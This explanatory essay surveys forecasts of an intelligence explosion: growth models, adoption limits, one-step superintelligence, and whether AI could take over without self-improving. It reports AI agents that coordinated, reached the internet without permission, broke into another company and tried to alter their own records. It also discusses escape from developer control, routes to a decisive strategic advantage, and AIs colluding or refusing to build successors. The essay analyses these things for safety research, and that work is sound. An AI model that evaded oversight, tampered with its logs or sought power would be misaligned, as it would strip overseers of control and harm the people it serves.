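A superhuman AI researcher could transform an AI company within months without changing most people's lives much. Before a better car battery is widely used, chemists have to find the material, engineers have to turn it into a cell that lasts for years, manufacturers have to build plants and line up suppliers, and drivers have to replace their cars. AI might cut the search for the material from five years to five months without affecting how long people keep their cars.

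Chan and colleagues accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation all take time. Anyone who expects rapid AI progress to transform the world therefore also needs an argument about these delays.

### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The paper compares how fast the human and AI research workforces grow, and its argument doesn't depend on a software intelligence explosion.

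Human research effort grows about 4% a year. To estimate the growth of AI research effort, MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two trends. Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows 2.5-fold. Companies could therefore run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this 600 times faster than human growth, dividing 2,400% by 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 80, since AI effort doubles every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years.

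While AI does little of the world's research, growth in its research effort barely affects the total. Once AI matches the effort of the world's roughly ten million human researchers, total research effort grows almost as fast as AI's does. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is likely to happen within two decades.

AI could supply that many researchers very quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million. But this assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models, which are not yet that good.

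In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, AI matches human researchers only after training runs have stopped growing, and there is no software feedback loop. Efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and computing power for running AI doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to grow at least 600-fold, and that ten-million-fold growth would bring more than 300 years of progress.

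The requirement is so high because ideas get harder to find and researchers duplicate each other's work. The requirement depends heavily on λ, the exponent for duplication in Jones's growth model. The table applies that model to a world in which research effort has been growing 4% a year and technology has been growing at a steady rate.

| λ | Growth in effort needed for a century of progress in a decade | Progress from ten-million-fold growth |
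|---|---|---|
| 1 (no duplication) | 850-fold | 320 years |
| 0.6 | 8,000-fold | 250 years |
| 0.3 | 2.8-million-fold | 120 years |

The conclusion still holds if much of the research effort is duplicated, but it requires both computing power and efficiency to keep increasing. If efficiency stopped improving, extra computing power alone would multiply research effort by about 1,000, which is enough if λ is 1 but far too little if it is 0.6.

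This arithmetic assumes that research consists only of thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that laboratories also need equipment and physical labour, and that some experiments, such as human drug trials, are hard to speed up. To allow for this, they require ten times as much growth in research effort. Their conservative case still easily meets that requirement unless λ is very low.

They also reply that abundant AI labour would make it possible to learn more from each experiment. If laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the best experiments and analysing the results. They add that people could move into running experiments, and robots could later take over.

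Their other reply is that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation, even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. This makes the claim easier to defend but less interesting. The past century's progress included penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons, and a century's worth concentrated in mathematics and software would change daily life much less.

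MacAskill and Moorhouse expect physical industry to catch up later, in what they call an industrial explosion. Once AI and robots can do nearly all skilled work, factories can make the robots and parts for more factories, and industrial output might double every few years or even every few months. People would have to help build the first capable robots, so growth would start gradually. A shortage of energy would not stop this growth early, because capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would provide 100 times as much energy as the world now uses.

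Economists have found this part of the argument fairly robust. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would by itself dramatically raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it.

### When scarce tasks hold back the economy

An average is the wrong way to combine fields if the economy needs all of them. Suppose a hospital stay requires a diagnosis that costs $500 and a bed that costs $500. If AI makes diagnosis a hundred times cheaper, the price of the stay falls only from $1,000 to $505, and the bed now accounts for 99% of it. In this pattern, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, whatever becomes cheap shrinks as a share of spending, so the economy depends more and more on whatever remains expensive.

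In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones model an economy in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, so the scarce tasks limit total output. In one of their examples, a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks is automated every year. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, yet growth stays steady and workers still receive about two thirds of all income.

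Growth stays steady because people crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, so each one gets more labour. If σ is 0.5 and the economy automates 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, long-run growth is about 2% a year. Steady growth can also be very fast. If the economy automated 10% of the remaining tasks each year, and could build machines quickly enough to do them, growth would be about 23% a year.

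In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) note that explosive growth is possible in this framework if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. They extend the model so that automation produces new ideas, which lead to further automation, and fit it to American data.

Their historical results show that automation matters even though each new machine helps only with its own tasks. They estimate that American business would have missed 87% of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Most of the gain came from moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines that keep improving.

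In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the broad historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, the economy takes more than 30 years to reach a singularity, with incomes becoming infinite around 2060 after machines take over the last human tasks.

These dates are rough. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated in each year, a measurement they describe as "heroic". The computer industry is also a limited guide to what would happen if AI could do nearly all mental work within a few years, because people designed and ran that industry throughout the period Jones and Tonetti studied.

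### Feedback between AI and other industries

Another group of economists, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), gets a much earlier date in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* by assuming that progress in one field helps research in others. Their model is a network of research sectors with two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback occurs when advances in one sector speed up research in another. For example, better software speeds up chip design, and better chips then run more AI. There is also economic feedback, such as when higher output pays for more research.

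Growth explodes in the model if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone. In a simple simulation that follows trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small share can matter. Suppose returns to software research, r, are 0.7, too low for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips. Returns to chip research may be about 7, based on Davidson's estimate for computer hardware. If AI does 5% of that research, chips add 5% of 7, or 0.35, to the feedback, bringing the total to 1.05, just above the threshold of 1.

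However, a better chip helps AI only after it is manufactured, and very few rounds of building chip factories would fit into six years. The simulation is therefore weaker evidence for the date of an explosion than for the claim that feedback between sectors can cause one when progress would otherwise fizzle out.

Davidson and colleagues find that the explosion can happen even while there are tasks AI can't do, if automation advances quickly enough. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's result, since both groups accept that scarce human tasks can hold back growth. Their very different dates depend largely on how quickly AI takes over those tasks.

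The economic feedback also makes AI progress depend on the outside world. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a loop in which higher output pays for more computing power and data, which could relieve the shortages that slow AI research. If businesses were slow to find profitable uses for AI, AI companies would have less money to spend on chips. A pure software explosion could continue for a while without this money, but a wider explosion could not.

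### The argument from slow adoption

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than AI capabilities will. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they call advanced AI transformative. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet.

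Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. But they also ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing, and whether regulators could work differently.

They also have doubts about the self-improvement loop itself. They think AI has improved much faster at tasks with checkable answers than at open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the resulting papers. Chan and colleagues report that another automated system got a paper through peer review, but for a workshop, where standards can be lower than at a main conference.

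One reply is that AI could do much of the adapting. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) quotes a prediction that once AI can do AI research, "automated AI engineers" will solve whatever problems still keep everything else from being automated. In medicine, AI could design smaller trials, find suitable patients, write applications for approval and help regulators read them.

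This reply is convincing for delays that consist of work. If paperwork and planning take up two years of a six-year approval process, AI could remove most of those two years. The reply is much less convincing for the other four years, which are spent watching whether patients stay healthy. AI can make the case for fewer years of observation, but a regulator still has to agree.

Change that takes a long time to arrive can still be large. If AI discovered a thousand promising drugs in one year and there were enough patients and hospitals to test them together, people would see little change for about the same six years, and then all the successful drugs would arrive at around the same time.

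The world can also change without everyone adopting AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that an industrial explosion could shift power towards countries that invest more of their output or ignore environmental rules. A country that adopts AI slowly might then end up weaker without slowing the change elsewhere.

The slow-adoption argument is weakest for harmful uses, which don't need a regulator's approval. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that the scarce tasks that delay AI's benefits may also bring its risks forward. An economy needs nearly all its essential parts to work, so someone who uses AI to break one of them, such as the financial system, can do enormous damage. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about disease. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to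 each patient.

Like Kapoor and colleagues, MacAskill and Moorhouse think human institutions change slowly, and they see this as the main reason to worry. They imagine the past century running ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They think AI advisers might help, but expect the speed of human thought and fixed political schedules to limit good decision-making.

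### The September 2026 warning

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, by Chan and colleagues, has 22 authors. They include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their companies did not issue the paper. Davidson, Eth and Korinek are also authors, so the paper is not independent support for their earlier work on explosive growth.

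Olson (2026), *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, is an Axios report of 28 September about this paper. Olson doesn't give the paper's title, but describes the same group of authors and quotes the paper's warning that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins. At one point Olson writes that self-improving AI "will" create an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say only that it could, as Olson acknowledges later in the article.

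Olson also mentions a scenario in which a year's worth of AI advances takes only weeks. In the paper's calculation, progress reaches that pace about a year and a half after full automation, if returns to research stay high and nothing else slows it.

Chan and colleagues think an explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades. They are also concerned about three dangers:

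- Dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than society can prepare for them.
- People could lose the expertise and the opportunities to notice faults in AI systems that other AI systems build.
- A state or company with a modest lead could become powerful enough to escape the checks that rivals, courts and legislatures now provide.

They give a real example of the loss of oversight. About 1,200 internal OpenAI agents, each supposed to be working alone on a cybersecurity test, coordinated through a makeshift message board. The agents got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of their actions. The case shows that AI agents can already get around the limits on a test, but not that they could keep operating once people tried to stop them.

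The paper recommends that governments first find out what is happening inside AI companies. Companies could report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Independent inspectors could work inside the companies, as they do at American nuclear plants.

Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare ways to slow the process, such as limits on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, and to rehearse their responses in war games. They think governments have to do this in advance because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing beforehand on a sign that the explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers, so that officials don't spend the crucial months arguing about whether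 anything unusual is happening.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the power to slow AI research is itself dangerous, because a government might use badly written rules to hold back every company except one it favoured.

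## How one development step could produce superintelligence

Every acceleration described so far takes many rounds of improvement, so long cycles or diminishing returns could stop it partway. These limits would be much less of an obstacle if a single development step produced superintelligence, because its builders wouldn't need a chain of AI systems that each design the next.

A single development step could produce superintelligence if a company trained a familiar kind of model with far more computing power than anyone has used before, or if researchers found a new method that learns far more from the same computing power. The training run would be very expensive and hard to hide, while a small group might be able to afford the new method.

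### A much larger training run

Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year. Redwood expected growth to slow to about 3.5-fold, partly because companies would stop making their runs longer. For one run to take AI from human level to superintelligence, a company would have to use far more computing power than this trend predicts, or a modest increase in computing power would have to produce a large gain in ability.

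The game of Go gives a rough idea of how far extra computing power can improve an AI's abilities. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that ten times as much computing power improved AlphaZero's play by 2 to 4 standard deviations of ability among human players. For AI that has caught up with top humans, he expects the same increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations.

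The table applies these rates to a system that starts as capable as the best human and must improve by three standard deviations, to a level that Greenblatt considers strongly superhuman.

| Standard deviations gained from ten times the computing power | Increase in computing power needed | Years of growth at 4.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Go, high estimate) | 6-fold | 1.1 |
| 2 (Go, low estimate) | 32-fold | 2.3 |
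| 1.2 (Greenblatt's expectation) | 316-fold | 3.8 |

At the higher Go rate, a company could make the jump in one run by bringing forward roughly a year of growth. At Greenblatt's rate, if the starting model cost $300 million to train, the larger one would cost about $95 billion. Better methods would reduce that cost, but a company would still have good reason to train models of intermediate size before spending so much. It would then see ability rising in those models. The Go rates are probably too optimistic for other work, because a Go program is given the exact rules and every game ends in a clear result.

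### The case for a new method

Byrnes thinks language models will never become superintelligent and expects somebody to find a different method that produces superintelligence. He cites the human brain as evidence that such a method exists. He describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as more or less a single learning algorithm made of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and computers. Since nobody knows how the cortex works, Byrnes concludes that AI researchers have yet to discover at least one powerful way of learning.

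A system that used this method would not need special training for each job. A person can get better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone running a research project first, and Byrnes expects the new AI to learn the same way. It might start out knowing nothing about cryptocurrency, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

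Byrnes also expects it to need very little computing power. He guesses that one gaming graphics chip could both train and run an AI that thinks as well and as fast as a person. Training would take about 2 × 10^22 operations, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Forethought's estimate for a human lifetime of learning is 50 times higher. Another commenter on the essay put the human figure at roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, which he or she estimated would cost $200,000. At the same price, the training run that Byrnes imagines would cost about $13,000.

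His boldest guess is that once the new method does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work. A team of 15 could do 30 person-years of work in two years. By his account, *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same progress.

Byrnes reasons that language models became useful quickly because they imitate human text. A method that learns from scratch lacks that head start, so he thinks most of the work is in reaching human level. AlphaZero's developers likewise needed a lot of work to match a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond one. Once such an AI reached that level, its developers could add artificial neurons, run it faster or let copies share what they learned. If they got stuck, they could look for ideas in 100,000 neuroscience papers that would suddenly make sense.

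Some of these steps have much more support than others.

| Step | What Byrnes offers in support |
|---|---|
| A compact, general learning method exists | An argument from the human brain |
| Language models can't reach superintelligence | A stated belief, with no argument in the essay |
| The new method needs about one gaming chip | A guess, based on his views about what the brain computes |
| At most 30 person-years separate impressive results from superintelligence | An argument that little work should remain, and a guess at the amount |
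| The work takes two years or less | An inference from the small amount of work, assuming that training takes weeks |
| Someone finds the method in 5 to 25 years | A guess |

In an interview with Liron (2026), host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes declined to describe his ideas about the method because he doesn't think the world is ready for it. This is responsible if he is right, but it means outsiders can't check the technical views behind his guesses.

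### Why the jump needs no self-improvement

In Bostrom's terms, most forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that resistance to improvement is high and rising, and that AI increases the research effort even faster. Byrnes instead expects resistance to drop when someone finds the right method.

Suppose 15 people spend ten years on a method that does nothing remarkable, and then find what it was missing. Over the next two years, the same 15 people develop it into superintelligence, without increasing their effort or using AI for any of the research. Byrnes thinks a single training run might even take the method from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent, possibly within a week.

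In this scenario, superintelligence comes partly from copying. Developers who had one human-level AI could run a million copies at a hundred times human speed. Byrnes counts a million fast, cooperating copies as a superintelligence, even though no AI would have improved its own design. The more the copies duplicated each other's research, the less they could achieve.

Byrnes accepts that the AI might improve itself, but thinks this would only shorten an already short period. He disagrees with Yudkowsky, who put much more weight on AI's skill at AI research. Byrnes expects that skill to come from a general competence that covers every other field, so an AI that had it would already be dangerous. Language models have developed less evenly. They write most of the code at some AI companies but still do poorly in tests of research judgement.

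### Whether weaker versions would come first

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that weaker versions of a valuable technology usually come before the powerful one. Companies sell and improve these versions, so the world changes gradually. In the scenario associated with him, the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it doubles within a single year. Even before AI reaches human level, developers could make up for the weaknesses of a mediocre learning method by copying their systems and running them faster.

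Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare when a lot of money is at stake. His exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, all of which he thinks could have come years earlier. The suitcase is a weak exception, though, because nobody was spending billions of dollars a year trying to improve suitcases.

Byrnes's stronger reply is that progress can be gradual only if something lets the method do impressive things but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't see what that would be. Greenblatt suggests it could be computing power, because an early version might need a thousand times as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. If one lifetime's worth costs $200,000, as estimated, training that version would cost $200 million, which a large AI company could afford. Greenblatt expects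 a version that can automate much of AI research to run on a large cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

Closing a thousandfold gap would take about seven and a half years if efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, as Tadepalli estimates for current models. A new method would probably improve faster, but even tenfold growth a year would take three years to close the gap, which is longer than Byrnes allows. He expects researchers to have done most of this work earlier, while the method still looked unimportant. That is possible if cheap experiments show what works. His case is also stronger because few companies would risk $200 million on a method with no impressive results, although a series of promising small results could attract the money step by step.

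Greenblatt also expects developers to combine an early version of the method with language models, which would smooth the transition. Byrnes doubts that combining them would help, and compares the two technologies to aeroplanes and rockets. A heat tile is essential to a spacecraft but doesn't improve an airliner. Similarly, the new method could be nearly complete without improving any existing product.

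The history of Go provides evidence both for and against a sudden jump past human ability. AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to beyond the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. But Go programs in general took many years to pass through the human range, and programs before AlphaGo Zero played quite well by using human games and rules of thumb.

### Many small gains or a few large ones

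In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that innovation consists mostly of small improvements, and that a mind's abilities depend more on how much it knows than on a clever design. He admired Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew too little. If he is right, a single discovery is unlikely to put one group far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky replied that small differences in design can matter enormously, as they seem to between chimpanzees and humans.

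Language models support part of each view. They use a general learning method, so nobody has to enter facts by hand, but they need to learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

Studies of AI efficiency give Hanson's claim about small improvements less support than one might expect. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the efficiency gains came from a few changes that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

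Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this history fits his expectation of a sudden jump. He thinks researchers usually get close to the best version of a method fairly quickly. He estimates that all the improvements to the core learning algorithm since the transformer add up to less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. If the new method also came close to its limit quickly, getting from its discovery to superintelligence would not take a long series of small gains. He adds that he is no expert on training language models and that the comparison is not strong evidence.

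The same history counts against his guess about computing power, because the largest gains came from ideas that work best in large runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the most valuable innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, depended on scale. The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable model from Meta took 30.8 million on better chips. A completely different method might not follow the pattern, but these examples give no reason to expect a huge gain on a single gaming chip.

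One of Byrnes's own examples also fits Hanson's emphasis on knowledge. Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a fall of about 600-fold. Byrnes estimates that better data contributed the most (roughly 8-fold), followed by cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold) and more efficient use of the hardware (2.5-fold). He replies that the new method wouldn't rely on human data the way language models do. But he models the method on people, who still need years of teaching before they can do research.

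### How simple the brain's method is

Evolution works in small steps, and a step usually has to be useful to survive. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* therefore argued that the brain's method must combine many innovations, perhaps 20, each possibly hard to find. Researchers with half of them might have an AI that was very expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. If the other ten each took 30 person-years to find, the remaining work would be 300 person-years, ten times the top of Byrnes's range.

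Another commenter replied that researchers need not find the parts in the order in which they evolved. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

Byrnes adds that a partial version would not count as impressive unless it did something language models can't. His small number therefore depends partly on how he defines "impressive". As language models improve, a new method has to be closer to completion before it counts as impressive, so less work remains after that point. But the world would also have stronger AI by then, so the new method's lead over its rivals would be smaller than its improvement over its own previous version.

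A simple method can also take a long time to find. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research to develop. Another critic doubted that there is anything left to find, because several alternatives to the transformer match it without doing much better. The brain may use methods that researchers already know, in a biological form they don't recognise.

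That last possibility is hard to reconcile with how little data people need. Byrnes estimates that language models train on tens of thousands of human lifetimes' worth of data. The difference is good evidence that the brain does something better, but the brain's advantage could come from one insight or from twenty.

### What language models have done since 2025

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that imitation naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge. He also thought they would never build a company with $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. In 2026 language models produced new mathematics on the unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture, which rules out a strict version of the limit to existing knowledge.

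He had already changed how he described the limit. In the interview with Liron, he said he no longer expected language models to "plateau", since they could keep improving in some ways without ever matching people in others. He also admitted some surprise at what they could do.

In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (mid-2026), Byrnes still thought language models couldn't do a certain kind of figuring things out, "not now and not ever". He noted that mathematicians with the right background could quickly follow the new results using concepts they already had. AlphaZero, by contrast, overtook centuries of human knowledge about chess and Go in training runs of 72 hours. Byrnes acknowledged that he found it hard to turn his view into concrete predictions.

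Byrnes's argument in that post is about where language models get their abilities. In an invented example, imitation raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10^100 to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Imitation accounts for about 322 doublings of that chance and reinforcement learning for only about 10, but those last ten make a useless system reliable. If a problem takes 20 correct steps, raising the success rate for each step from 10% to 95% raises the chance of solving it from 1 in 10^20 to 36%. Even if Byrnes is right about where most of the ability came from, his argument doesn't show how much a little more training could improve a model.

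Byrnes suggested one test. If he spent a year inventing an unusual programming language and published none of it, he guesses that he would use it better than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He also thinks language models imitate minutes or hours of human work much better than weeks or months. Liron mentioned a measured time horizon of 14 hours. If it grew tenfold a year, it would reach 140 hours, or three and a half working weeks, by early 2027. However, METR's tasks have clear goals, and Byrnes doubts whether AI can keep building new concepts on other new concepts.

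### If existing AI finds the new method first

Byrnes's case for a new method doesn't depend on his being right about language models, because a better way of learning could exist however good they become. But capable language models might themselves discover it. In 2025 he expected them to help only in the way search engines and programming libraries do. That is harder to believe now that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's model research and language models have produced new mathematics.

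AI does best at research when a score shows which ideas work. A learning method can be scored, for example by how much a system learns from a fixed amount of data, so AI agents could test thousands of candidates. But if Byrnes is right that the method does little until it is nearly complete, the scores would give the agents few clues until then, and they would need the research judgement that they have so far lacked.

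Byrnes also replies that it doesn't matter much to him who makes the discovery, because he is worried about what happens afterwards. Under the broad definition, an AI that found the method would be taking part in recursive self-improvement, but the jump that followed still wouldn't need a long chain of successors. The jump could even be faster, because ten thousand AI researchers working at human speed could do 30 person-years of work in about a day if they divided it perfectly. Most of the time would then go to training runs, which Byrnes thinks would take a couple of weeks. In that case the new method would probably appear inside a large AI company, where thousands of capable AI systems were already at work, rather than in a basement.

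## Whether a superintelligence could take over without improving itself

An AI system has to be better than human researchers at building AI to start an intelligence explosion, and better than humanity at gaining and keeping power to take over the world. *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* (Alex Mennen, 2017) argues that AI could surpass humans at either skill first. If it gets better at building AI first, an explosion would probably soon give it a decisive strategic advantage, but if it gets better at gaining and keeping power first, it could take over without an explosion.

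Mennen made a modest case for the second order. Relative to how hard people find them, some tasks are much easier for AI than others, and in 2017 AI could do hardly any AI research. He therefore thought such research might turn out to be one of the hardest tasks to automate. That is less plausible now that Claude leads some of Anthropic's model research, although AI still does poorly in tests of research judgement.

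A takeover could be harder than an intelligence explosion because the AI would have to overcome everyone who resists, including governments with armies, and not just outperform AI researchers. But a takeover could also be easier, because the AI might need to exploit only one weakness that people have overlooked, while an explosion requires a long run of successful improvements.

A one-step superintelligence would have both skills from the start, so its first move would depend on whether it had a reason to avoid improving itself.

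### Why an AI might not build a successor

Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI with goals of its own might decline to improve itself, even though greater capability would seem to help with almost any goal. Its successor could have different goals and be too capable to stop. People have the same reason to worry about building smarter AI. Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a system behaves, so the argument doesn't require AI to have feelings.

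Copying the goal into the successor may not solve the problem. Suppose an AI's goal is to maximise the number of paper clips it makes itself. If it gives a more capable AI the same goal, the new AI counts only its own clips. The two then compete for the same steel, and the original is weaker. Even if both worked towards a shared total, training the new AI could produce unwanted subgoals.

Mennen thinks this obstacle would be small for an AI with an explicit description of its preferences, because it could pass that description on. Current models have no such description. Whatever preferences they have are spread across billions of numbers that nobody fully understands.

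In Salib's account, whether an AI that can improve itself does so depends on whether it can recognise the danger and whether it can make a successor share its goals. If it can't yet recognise the danger, it goes ahead. If it recognises the danger but can't make a successor share its goals, it declines. If it can do both, it goes ahead safely, at least from its own point of view. Salib thinks AI at roughly the human level will probably be in the second position, as people are now. He predicts progress would then level off for a time, "at least if AIs have their way".

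An AI that doesn't want to build a successor may be unable to stop one from being built. One commenter on *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* (KvmanThinking, 2025) expects developers to make AI do the work as soon as it can. Language models already do much of the work on their successors when companies ask them to. Another commenter imagines 100 AI agents, 99 of which refuse to build a successor because it might not share their goals, while the last builds one because it doesn't care. Salib argues that AI systems could agree to hold back, because some results in game theory suggest they can cooperate more easily than people. But such an agreement would have to include systems that had nothing to lose by breaking it.

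Reluctance to self-improve therefore matters most for an AI that has escaped its developers' control. Such an AI could still be dangerous, because it could seek power without creating a rival. Salib presents his argument as a reason to lower estimates of existential risk, but if AI can take over without improving itself, reluctance may only affect whether takeover comes before or after self-improvement.

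### Routes to a decisive advantage

Bostrom's route to takeover relies on the superintelligence being far more capable than people. It makes better plans than any person could, invents technology that people can't match and is extremely persuasive. He also lists AI research among its abilities, but a superintelligence built in one step could have the others without having done any AI research.

Holden Karnofsky thinks such a margin may be unnecessary, because many systems with roughly human abilities could be enough. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he imagines that a company develops human-level AI around 2036. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimates that the computing power used for training could then run several hundred million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's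 working-age population. If the copies earned money and rented more computers, there could soon be billions.

Chan and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI's present computing power is lower, at about 20 million human-equivalent workers. That would be a huge organisation, but it is only about 0.4% of the world's working-age population. The number of AI workers also doesn't show how much they could do. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* questions whether people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers who appeared within a year, or find enough suitable work for them.

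Running more copies of the same model is not self-improvement, but Karnofsky adds that the copies could research how to use computing power more efficiently, which would allow even more copies. That would be a software feedback loop, so a takeover without an intelligence explosion could not rely on it.

Kaj Sotala thinks the important question is which abilities an AI needs and how far above the human level each must be. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), he argues that a small edge in one crucial ability could be enough if attack is easier than defence. He cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who points out that an attacker needs only one success, so defenders have to stop every attack. If this is right, disputes about how far intelligence can rise above the human level may not matter much.

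How capable an AI must be to take over also depends on what it values. A system that cares about the people alive today would have to gain power without harming them. This could take more skill, because it rules out options that a system indifferent to people would have.

AI could also gain power without attacking anyone. A reader of Sotala's essay suggested that AI systems might gradually become better than people at more and more jobs until they dominated the economy. In 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky describes people giving more and more responsibility to AI that has always behaved well. AI could gain power this way without a sudden advantage, but in Karnofsky's version people also keep making the AI more capable, so an intelligence explosion could still happen along the way.

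### The scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put takeover before self-improvement in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central story is about Sable, an AI that escapes the control of the company that built it. According to SuperSummary's study guide, Sable tries to improve itself but meets the obstacle Salib describes. More training would change its goals, and it isn't intelligent enough to redesign itself by hand without changing them.

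Sable therefore seeks power first. Three years after its creation, when people have already lost control, it finally understands its own workings well enough to write a better version of itself. It then improves itself repeatedly and quickly becomes a superintelligence.

The novelist Max Harms says in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Yudkowsky and Soares chose this order to show that their argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion. He was answering Clara Collier, who argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that the book's certainty of disaster makes sense only if AI progress is sudden.

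Sable does build some AI before it takes over. Passages quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describe versions that are smarter than Sable in one narrow field but limited so that they follow orders, which makes them useful without making them rivals. This still counts as recursive self-improvement under the broad definition, so the story shows a takeover without an intelligence explosion, but not without any improvement in AI.

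In another way, the story claims more than the case for a one-step superintelligence requires, because Sable isn't yet a superintelligence when it takes over. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says Yudkowsky and Soares think even an AI like a "moderately genius human" would defeat humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster than people and work without rest.

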